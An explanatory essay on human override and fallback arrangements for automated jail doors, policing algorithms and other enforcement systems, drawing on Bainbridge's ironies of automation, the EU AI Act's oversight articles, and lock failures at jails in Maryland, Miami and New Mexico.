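# Human Override and Fallback When Automated Justice and Security Systems Fail

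## Override, fallback and the ways a system can fail

An *override* is a person's action that stops, reverses or replaces what a working automated system is doing. A *fallback* is the arrangement that does the system's job when the system cannot. Both are especially important in *physical enforcement*, which means making people comply through locks, confinement, arrest or weapons. Jails operate cell doors from control rooms, electronic tags report where offenders are, software alerts bring armed police to schools, and some air-defence batteries can fire without waiting for an order. In each case, someone is supposed to be able to overrule the machine or take over from it. Much of what is known about whether people can do this in practice comes from aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations.

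### Locks and safe states

A cell door has to keep prisoners from escaping, but it also has to open when the building is on fire. On the night of 26 October 2005, a fire broke out in a detention centre at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Fire at the detention centre Schiphol-Oost*, guards opened 21 of 26 cells and got 32 people out, but eleven people died. The Namibian's *Eleven killed in fire at Amsterdam airport jail* reports that guards could open the doors only by hand, one at a time. The safety board also found that the fire spread from cell 11 because its door was open, according to DutchNews' *Ministers resign over Schiphol fire report* (2006).

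The designer of an electric lock must choose in advance what the door will do when the power fails. A *fail-secure* lock stays locked because it needs power to withdraw the latch, while a *fail-safe* lock opens because it needs power to hold the door shut (Security Sales & Integration, *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System*).

Most buildings avoid the dilemma because their locks restrict entry but not exit. The US National Institutes of Health bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) notes that most electromechanical locks let people walk out at any time, and that a fail-secure lock without power stays locked on the secure side. The International Building Code, a model code for American states and cities, requires that an exit door unlatch with a single motion. It exempts places of detention or restraint, as iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Commentary Normal Locking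 Arrangements* (2022) shows. A cell cannot avoid the dilemma in this way because its lock must be able to both confine and release the person inside.

Engineers call a condition in which a stopped system does no harm a *safe state*. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) advised automatic shut-down wherever it is simple and cheap, but pointed out that an aircraft in the air cannot just be shut down, because someone or something has to stabilise it. Cell doors and air-defence batteries are closer to the aircraft. A battery that stops firing spares whatever it might have hit by mistake, but leaves the people behind it undefended. If face-matching software goes down, by contrast, police can go on investigating without it. Where neither "on" nor "off" is harmless, a person or another system has to take over once the machine is switched off.

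### Overruling a system and replacing one

Overruling a working system mostly takes judgement. The system runs as designed but reaches a wrong result, such as marking the wrong man as a suspect, and someone has to notice the mistake without a fault warning. When a system stops, everyone may agree that it has failed, and the main difficulty is doing its work by hand, such as opening doors and checking alerts.

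Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. "Handover" means taking control when a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and it requires a person who already understands the situation. "Error detection" means spotting bad behaviour and deciding whether to override it. It depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognise them and whether the available interventions work. They rank error detection as more demanding. That ranking is doubtful for a jail or a monitoring centre, where staff who understand the situation can still have more work than they can handle after a handover.

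*Fallback capacity* is how much of the normal workload the fallback can carry, and for how long. In a hypothetical system that screens 2,000 alerts a day, three officers are on duty and each can check 40 alerts a day by hand. Together they can handle 120, or 6% of the load, until they need to sleep. Even if they check each of those alerts correctly, the other 94% go unchecked.

Building codes are among the few documents that set such a limit in numbers. New York City's code lets certain jails do without remote unlocking of occupied rooms only if staff can move people to a refuge area within three minutes by opening no more than ten locks with no more than two keys. The *Code of Massachusetts Regulations*, from the Massachusetts State Board of Building Regulations and Standards, has nearly the same text.

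Some failures make it hard to tell a system that is wrong from one that has stopped. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. Her rule was that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If a control panel freezes while it shows every door locked, the officers in front of it believe they are supervising a working system when they need a substitute for it.

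With a *human in the loop*, a system acts only after a person approves, while with a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "in the loop" to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses also feed further training. For locks and weapons, the useful sense is authorisation.

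If the person responsible is absent, confused or busy, a system with a human in the loop does nothing, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead. Requiring approval is often the safer design for firing a missile at an unidentified aircraft. It may not be for unlocking a cell door in a fire, because the door stays locked until someone approves.

These roles usually fall to the *residual staff*, the people an organisation keeps after automating most of the work. They tend to have both jobs, overruling the system while it is running and doing its work when it fails. If managers keep only enough staff for an ordinary day, there will be too few to take over when the system fails.

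### Six conditions for an override path

An *override path* is everything a human intervention passes through, from the warning sign to the lock, weapon or officer it must reach. For the intervention to succeed, six things have to hold:

1. Notice: someone learns that something is wrong while it still matters.
2. Understanding: that person works out what the system is doing and what should happen instead.
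3. Authority: the person may intervene, and knows it, without waiting for a permission that would come too late.
4. Time: the harm is slow enough for a person to get there first.
5. A working channel: the command reaches the lock, the weapon or the officer and takes effect there.
6. Enough people: there are hands for every door or post that needs them.

Research on oversight supports most of this list. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into having the relevant information, detecting it and interpreting it correctly. They divide intervention into the overseer's capability, which includes authority and skill, and the feasibility of the action in the circumstances. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to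 information, agency and "fitting intentions". It also describes how each condition can be met formally but not in practice, as when operators with formal authority hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, or when their controls are too slow or too obscure to use.

The six do not include intentions. They cover only whether a willing person could succeed, since a guard who wants the door shut will keep it shut however good the wiring is. Neither of those two frameworks treats staff numbers separately, but for locks this is necessary. New York City's code combines numbers, time and channel by requiring that staff in the jails it covers be able to release the locks within two minutes "with the minimum available staff at any time". The smallest night shift must therefore be able to meet the limit, and a drill with a full day crew is weak evidence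 that it can.

Small weaknesses add up quickly along such a path. Suppose that each condition holds with probability 0.95, given that the ones before it have held. The probability that all six hold is the product:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

The path works in about 74% of emergencies, although no single part of it looks bad. For the whole path to work 95% of the time, each condition would have to hold just over 99.1% of the time.

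The words "given that the ones before it have held" make the multiplication correct even when the conditions depend on one another, as they generally do. For example, an officer who notices a fire late also has less time to respond, and a short-staffed shift is more likely to notice late. Tests that check each part on its own, at a quiet time, don't measure the conditional probabilities used in the formula.

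The 0.95 figure is invented, and real figures are hard to find even in industries that have looked for them. Chemical plants use a method called layer of protection analysis, in which engineers credit each safeguard with a measured reduction in risk. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* reports that human error is so hard to estimate and measure that some companies give human safeguards no credit. Where companies do give credit, the amount depends partly on the response time, the operator's training and the reliability of the alarm, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, and floods of alarms affect how well operators respond. A fire protection document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls manual actions by operators "typically less reliable than passive features" such as fire barriers. These sources don't give a figure for a jail,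 but they suggest that anyone who assumes a human override works nearly every time should have to justify that assumption.

### Failures that disable the backup too

A backup can compensate for an unreliable part, but how much it helps depends on whether both can fail for the same reason. In a *common-mode failure*, one cause disables both the main system and its backup.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. A system fails once in 1,000 hours, roughly every six weeks of continuous running. Its backup fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both are out together once in 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 hours, or about every eleven years. Now suppose that 10% of the main system's failures also disable the backup. In the other 90% the backup still fails one time in 100, so the rate at which both are out is

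(1/1,000) × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109 per hour,

or about once in 9,200 hours. Eleven years has shrunk to a little over one.

Money is better spent on separating the two systems than on improving the backup. Even a backup that never failed on its own would lengthen the interval only slightly, to 10,000 hours, because the shared cause would remain. Halving the share of common failures from 10% to 5% would lengthen it to about 16,800 hours.

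Layer of protection analysis requires each safeguard to be independent of both the event that starts the trouble and the other safeguards, according to the Process Improvement Institute. In enforcement, independence from the starting event is harder to achieve, because the emergency that calls for an override can also make it unusable. A fire that makes it necessary to open the cells can also burn cables and fill the corridor a guard would have to walk through with smoke. At Schiphol, the skylights did not work and smoke could build up, DutchNews reported. The New York City code partly addresses this problem by requiring emergency power and a manual release at each power-operated door, with exceptions for small facilities and those with mechanical remote releases. A manual release still works when the electrical system fails, but only if someone can reach the door.

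When an automated system fails, operators can lose information as well as control. Bainbridge described operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays but lose them in an emergency, just when they must take over from the computer. She endorsed the old-fashioned remedy of wiring the instruments for the most important readings directly and leaving only the detail to software.

### Bainbridge's ironies

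The invented example treated the backup's failure rate as fixed at one in 100, but the backup for automation is commonly a person. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* gives reasons to think that people's failure rate is not fixed, and that good automation raises it. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to remove them, but leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the rare and difficult cases, and often nobody has thought about how to support the people doing them.

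Operators also lose physical skills they don't use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at running it by hand. Their knowledge fades too, because people quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They don't retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

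An operator who takes over also needs to know what is going on. Operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must decide on minimal information. Since takeover usually means that something is already wrong, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

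Watching the machine in the meantime does not keep people ready. Vigilance studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. People also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster and from more data than any human could handle, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

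Staff who take over less often may lose enough skill to cancel out a gain in the main system's reliability. Suppose engineers improve the main system so that it fails once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 1,000, but the staff, who now take over a tenth as often, fail on one demand in 10 instead of one in 100. The system and the staff would still fail together once in 100,000 hours. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that skill decays at that rate. Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else giving them simulator practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

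Her paper is a short review with no experiment of its own, and not all of it applies to enforcement. Much of what she wrote about manual skill concerns the fine timing an operator needs to control a temperature or a flow, which turning a key in a lock does not require. Her points about attention and the slow build-up of awareness apply much better, as does her point about knowledge, since an officer who has never evacuated a wing by hand does not know which door sticks.

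Simulators are also limited, because nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. For those cases Bainbridge wanted training in general strategies, and she found it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to remove or control, although few of their usual solutions would work without it. This is compatible with the nuclear regulator's low opinion of manual actions, because a fire barrier is more dependable than a person when designers foresaw the failure, but a person may be the only safeguard when they did not.

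Lost practice mainly damages the fallback. The override is also vulnerable to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not report. For example, an officer may trust a panel that shows every door as green, or ignore a smell of smoke because no alarm has sounded. Experimenters have measured this tendency, and under the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to guard against it. Of the six conditions, it affects notice and understanding, so it can defeat an override before authority, time or wiring matters. Afterwards, the individual at the controls often gets the blame. The EDPS argues that when a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system let alerts pile up unmanaged and why the procedures gave too little guidance.

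## What the law asks of human overseers and how people behave in the role

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of the override path a legal requirement. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools for policing, border control and biometric identification. Under the Act, the company that develops such a system is the *provider*, and the body that uses it, such as a police force, is the *deployer*. An ordinary control panel for cell doors contains no AI, so it probably falls outside these rules. Armed forces have their own rules, such as the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons.

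### Articles 14, 26 and 15

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. Providers can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists five things that an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

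- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

These duties require providers to make oversight possible, so a provider could meet them even if no overseer ever corrected a mistake. The item on automation bias requires especially little, since knowing about the bias may not prevent it.

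Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the recital on this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

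How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Now suppose that 15% of false matches are such close lookalikes that anybody would accept them, and that each checker independently accepts 5.9% of the rest, which again makes about 20% overall. Both then accept

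0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153,

or about 15%. The second checker has caught about a quarter of the first one's errors instead of four-fifths. The lookalikes cause a common-mode failure. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which one person reviews another's decision, from parallel ones, in which neither knows what the other decided. Parallel checking stops the first person from influencing the second, but both still see the same lookalike.

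The two-person rule also has a large exception. It does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption has to come from the law, so police cannot grant it to themselves. But these are the fields where a wrong match can get someone jailed, as has happened in American arrests that began with facial recognition.

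Deployers have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, has the same wording. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when they follow its instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect or convicted person must get authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts.

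The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is one permitted method among others.

The three articles cover the six conditions for an override path unevenly:

| Condition | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Notice | The overseer can monitor the system and detect anomalies (Article 14) |
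| Understanding | The overseer knows the system's limits and can interpret its output (Article 14) |
| Authority | The overseer can disregard or reverse the output (Article 14) and has the necessary authority (Article 26) |
| Time | No time limit |
| A working channel | A stop button or similar procedure (Article 14); resilience to faults (Article 15) |
| Enough people | "Necessary support", with no number (Article 26) |

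Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A police force could give one trained and fully authorised officer more alerts than anyone could read, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that the officer lacked "necessary support". By contrast, an inspector can measure whether a jail meets New York City's limits of three minutes and ten locks.

### When the duties begin

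As of October 2026, none of these duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

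Systems already on the market have longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules apply to these systems only if someone substantially modifies them, but that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large EU databases. A police force that already uses a risk-scoring tool could therefore keep using it for almost four more years before the Act's oversight rules apply, as long as no one substantially modifies it.

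### Stopping a system that holds or tracks people

Stopping a system that holds or tracks people can itself cause harm because the system, like an air-defence battery, may be protecting someone.

A monitoring centre might use AI software to follow the electronic tags of 400 offenders and warn police when one of them approaches the home of a person he has threatened. If the software starts sending officers after men who are asleep in their own beds, the operator may stop it. That ends the false alarms, which protects the people wearing the tags, but it also ends the real warnings. The people who had been threatened are then in more danger than before and may not know it. Leaving the software on is not clearly better, because officers busy with false alarms will respond late to real ones.

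Article 14 requires a halt in a safe state but does not define a safe state. Recital 75, in a copy on the site of DATUREX, a German data protection firm, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets anomalies or leaves set boundaries. Such plans address harm that the system itself is causing. But the threatened people in the example need a fallback with enough staff to watch the tags, which Article 15 permits but does not require. Article 26 can make matters worse, because it requires a deployer who finds a risk to suspend the system "without undue delay" but does not require the deployer to have a replacement ready.

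Oversight measures have to be commensurate with the risks and the context, so a regulator could sensibly read the text to mean that a tracking system has no safe state unless staff can take over the tracking. But no regulator will be able to enforce that reading before the duties begin.

If AI software decided which cell doors to open, a "stop" button should remove the software's control but leave the motors and the officers' own switches working. A button that cut the power would also disable the controls staff need as a fallback. A prison could test this in a drill by pressing the button and timing how long staff take to open a door without the software.

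### How often people overrule a system, and how often they are right

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This may reflect automation bias, but careful officers would produce the same figure if the system were right 95% of the time and they caught every mistake.

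An override rate reveals little. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm sorts 1,000 cases into high and low risk and gets 100 wrong. Officers change 50 of its scores.

| Which scores the officers change | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores spoiled | Wrong scores at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 wrong and 25 right | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 50 at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |

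The officers override 5% of scores in every row, but their overrides halve the errors in one row and add 40 errors in another. When a score has only two levels, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them change a wrong score.

The harm done by each kind of error matters as well as accuracy. Suppose missing a dangerous man is ten times as bad as protecting someone who did not need it. If *p* is the chance that a case with a low score is dangerous, raising the score is worthwhile when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). Most of the officer's changes could then be good decisions even if they proved unnecessary.

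Outside a laboratory, it is often impossible to tell whether the human or the algorithm was right. If police raise a woman's risk level and protect her, and she comes to no harm, either the original score was correct or the protection worked. A judge who detains a defendant against an algorithm's advice never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

Experimenters can get around this by using cases with known answers. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was limited but easy to follow. Article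 14 relies on interpretation tools to help overseers, but a clear explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. Both experiments are evidence that trained professionals are prone to automation bias, but because they studied medical decisions, they are weaker evidence of how strong that bias is in a police control room.

A 2025 study by the EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct unfair AI recommendations. In its experiments, 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system without that design, and others saw none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If police officers behave in the same way, they will be more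 likely to correct errors that their force cares about, such as a missed offender, than errors that harm a wrongly suspected person.

Managers can also keep override rates low. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had too much work and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees passed notices without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. Warning such employees about automation bias would have done little good.

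Even a willing police force may struggle to find a suitable overseer. Under Article 14, an overseer should both understand the system's limits and decide when to disregard its output. In *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, Brandner and Louban (2024) interviewed German police investigators, data analysts and other specialists. They found that investigators often did not know enough about how the systems worked, while analysts did not necessarily know enough about the case to judge what a result meant. Brandner and Louban suggest creating posts that combine the two kinds of expertise, but they think wider changes may be needed because they also found unclear responsibilities and a poor culture around errors.

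### The case against relying on individual overseers

The EDPS lists a dozen mistaken assumptions behind human oversight, several of which these cases already illustrate. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. A system may not detect that a case is unusual, and even one that detects high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case to a person. Others concern the combination of person and machine, which people expect to perform better than either alone. It can perform worse, because the human slows the system down and the system's framing distorts the human's judgement.

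Another mistake on the list is treating oversight as a remedy for a defective system. Organisations may test a product less thoroughly because they expect an overseer to catch its errors. The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as if it made the decisions itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty of them, all proposed or enacted legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Article 26 of the AI Act similarly forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on a biometric match from recorded material, though an officer who glances at the match and agrees with it has arguably complied.

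Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. He proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution, rather than banning algorithms or leaving them unsupervised. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a person checking each result.

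The best feature of this proposal is that it puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system. A police force that wanted a tool like VioGén would have to show that officers' changes improve the results, and a 95% agreement rate would not be enough. But Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. He discusses catching errors but leaves open who takes over after a breakdown. Public review might keep a bad system out of a jail, but an approved system can still fail, and someone has to be there to open the doors if it does.

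### When checking means doing the work again

Most of the systems discussed so far produce a score, a category or a match. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, can also write an intelligence summary or an assessment of a witness statement. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, argues that human checking fails for this kind of work in policing.

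Relins and Birks reason that the officer and the machine do different jobs when the machine produces a risk score. The machine has a known error rate on a defined task, and the officer decides whether its result makes sense given facts it did not have. When the machine produces a written analysis, it does the officer's own job. The officer can find a mistake only by already knowing the correct analysis, in which case the machine is not needed, or by working it out independently, which saves no time. They conclude that police cannot have both the full labour saving and meaningful oversight of the same work.

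The text itself gives the officer little help. Relins and Birks cite research showing that a model's account of its reasoning often leaves out what determined its answer. They also doubt that limiting close checks to "high-stakes" uses would solve the problem, because a routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. They recommend that police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific policing tasks.

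Their argument rests on logic rather than experiment, and it is stronger for some errors than for others. If a model summarises 300 pages of messages and gives a page number for each of 20 claims, an officer can look up all 20 much faster than reading the file, and will find any claim that the cited page does not support. But if the model left out the one message that clears the suspect, the officer will not find it without reading the rest. Checking is therefore quicker than redoing the work for unsupported claims but not for omissions, which can matter just as much in a criminal investigation.

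### Designing the overseer's job

The best reply to these criticisms is that most of the failures happened in badly designed jobs. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, but they treat it as work that an organisation has to assign and train people for, and they propose dividing it into at least three layers. In a police force, an officer could check individual alerts as they arrive, a technical team could look for declining performance over weeks of data, and a compliance officer could enforce the legal limits. The officer on shift would then not be expected to notice a pattern that is visible only across thousands of cases.

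Workload shapes how people approach oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and they preferred selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the system reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. The workshops did not test whether a job designed this way leads to fewer missed errors.

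Some of the measures the EDPS recommends have more direct support. Research has found that people show less automation bias if they experience the system's failures during training. Overseers can also record their own judgement before they see the system's, which reduces its influence on them and leaves a record of how often they disagree with it.

Threat Image Projection, a method used in airport security, also addresses the measurement problem. It inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The employer knows which threats are fictional, so it can count how many each screener misses. A police force could plant false matches among the faces its officers check and learn how often they reject a wrong match, which an override rate alone cannot show. The force would have to keep planted matches from leaving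 the screening room, since officers might arrest someone because of one.

Good oversight takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a system produces 200 alerts a day. One officer who spends a minute approving each can finish in under three and a half hours. If officers spend ten minutes forming their own view of each alert before they see the system's, the work takes just over 33 hours, or more than four eight-hour shifts. Having two people do this separately takes more than eight shifts. An agency that bought the system to reduce its staff will be tempted to go back to one-minute approvals.

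## Jails with remotely controlled doors

Like automated alerts, remotely controlled cell doors tempt managers to save on staff. One person at a panel can open and lock dozens of doors that officers would otherwise have to operate with keys. A jail can then run with fewer officers, but its managers may not learn whether those officers can cope without the panel until it fails. Doors opened or stopped working at jails in Maryland, Florida and New Mexico between 2013 and 2022. In 2025, ten men broke out of a New Orleans jail where the locks had been faulty for years.

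### From the control room to the lock

An officer in a control room operates a door by pressing a button or touching a symbol on a screen. The command goes to a door controller, a small industrial computer that switches power to the motor or latch in the door. In many systems, a sensor detects whether the door is shut and locked, and the control panel displays the result. Cameras let the officer see who is at the door before opening it. An officer at the door can usually work the lock with a key instead.

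Designs vary, but the parts generally depend on one another like this:

| Part | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel | Sends commands and displays the state of the doors | Power and a link to the controllers |
| Door controller | Operates a group of locks | Power and a link to the panel |
| Electric lock | Holds or releases one door | Power, a controller and a latch that moves freely |
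| Camera | Shows who is where | Power, a network and somebody watching |
| Key | Opens or locks one door | An officer at the door and a latch that moves freely |

A generator can keep the electrical parts running during a power cut, but it doesn't help if the network fails. If the cameras share a network with the office computers, one fault can disable both. Like other industrial computers, door controllers can have security flaws that an intruder could exploit. The key needs neither power nor a network, so it is the natural fallback, but if the latch jams, neither the key nor the motor may be able to open the door.

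A jail in Stephens County, Georgia, replaced its old locks after prisoners learned to work them open and leave their cells during lockdowns. The 105 new electronic locks cost nearly $464,000, or about $4,400 each, according to Purcell's *$464,000 security upgrade completed at Stephens County jail*. Staff control the new locks from a central station, and an alarm alerts them if someone tries to disable one.

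### Five hundred open doors in Maryland

At about 12:20 a.m. on Saturday 27 April 2013, more than 500 cell doors unlocked at the same time at the Montgomery County Correctional Facility in Boyds, Maryland. Chasmar (2013) attributed this to a computer malfunction, which took an hour to fix. Meanwhile, about 20 extra police cars formed a perimeter, and no prisoner tried to escape.

The police could not relock the cells, but they could still keep the prisoners away from the public. This fallback did not depend on the jail's computers, so the fault that opened the doors could not disable it. However, the perimeter of cars would not have protected anyone inside if prisoners had attacked each other or the officers.

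Fail-secure locks, which stay locked when the power fails, would not necessarily have helped. If a computer wrongly sends an unlock command to every door, the locks still have power and open as designed.

The locks had already disengaged that Tuesday, according to the county's corrections director, Arthur Wallenstein, and officials were still looking for the cause after it happened a second time. When a jail's doors open by themselves for unknown reasons, staff should expect it to happen again. The jail cannot close while engineers investigate, but it can add officers to the night shift beforehand instead of calling the police after the doors open again.

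### The confirmation prompt in Miami

Seven weeks later, a release at the Turner Guilford Knight Correctional Center in Miami-Dade County did lead to violence. The jail was getting a computerised security system as part of a $1.4 million upgrade, and the new control panel had a group-release button that opened every cell in a unit. The Miami Herald's *Video shows security breach, inmate attack at Miami-Dade jail* reports that staff used the button for quick headcounts in dormitory-style units. They had no need for it in K-81, a maximum-security wing with single cells, where prisoners were not allowed to mix.

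On 20 May 2013 all the doors in K-81 opened. No fights broke out, and the officers on duty insisted that nobody had pressed the button that opens every door. Technicians then added a second prompt, so that an officer who pressed the button had to confirm the command. On the night of 13 June the doors opened again. Surveillance video shows prisoners, apparently armed with homemade knives, cornering another man on the upper tier. He jumped to the floor below, breaking an ankle and fracturing a vertebra, before officers arrived and pushed the prisoners back into their cells.

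The jail's review of the computer gave "operator" error as the cause. That could mean an honest mistake, but the officer would have had to press the button and then confirm the command. Nobody in K-81 had a routine reason to use the function, so there was little chance to form the habit of clicking through the confirmation, as people do with prompts they see every day.

An officer might instead have opened the doors on purpose. The prisoners came out quickly and seemed prepared, and the corrections director, Tim Ryan, called the incident "suspicious". The prompt would not have stopped a corrupt officer, who could have pressed twice. But prisoners who had seen their doors open on 20 May could have decided, without help from staff, what to do if it happened again.

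The officers again denied pressing anything and said the panel's lighting had stopped at the moment of the malfunction. If they were right, the fault was in the new system and the prompt was irrelevant, because the command never passed through it. The computer's record contradicts them, but a faulty system might also log a false command as an operator's. Video of the officers' hands at the panel would have been better evidence.

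CBS News' *Security Breach At Dade Jail Blamed On "Human Error"* reported that prosecutors and the corrections department were still investigating that August. Based on the evidence public at the time, an honest mistake looks like the least likely of these explanations, although it is the one the prompt was best suited to prevent.

Removing the button from K-81 would have been a better repair. The wing did not need it, and without it no officer could have opened every cell at once, whether through carelessness or corruption. In units that do need group release, a jail could require a second officer at another panel to confirm it. Neither change would stop a faulty controller from opening the doors by itself, so the jail also needs officers close enough to step in. The injured man's lawyer said nobody was around to protect him when the doors opened.

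### Keys without cameras in New Mexico

On 5 January 2022, a ransomware attack hit the government of Bernalillo County, New Mexico. At the county's Metropolitan Detention Center, which houses about 1,200 people, the automatic doors stopped working and staff had to use keys, according to StateScoop's *Ransomware attack prompted county jail to put inmates in lockdown* (2022). The doors were working again that evening, but the cameras and internet connection stayed down longer. Staff had to sit in the car park to look up prisoners' records on web-based systems that the attack had not compromised.

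The jail confined nearly all prisoners to their cells. They could still leave for medical care, but they lost their visits and free time outside. The county's lawyer told a federal court that the lack of cameras was a "significant security concern" whenever prisoners were out of their cells.

The county was bound by a settlement in *McClendon v. City of Albuquerque*, a 1995 lawsuit over jail conditions. According to Boetel's *Cyberattack leads to N.M. jail lockdown, settlement violations*, the county filed an emergency notice that it could not comply. The jail had restricted time out of cells and could no longer gather the data that the settlement required. Technicians got some of the cameras working over the following weekend.

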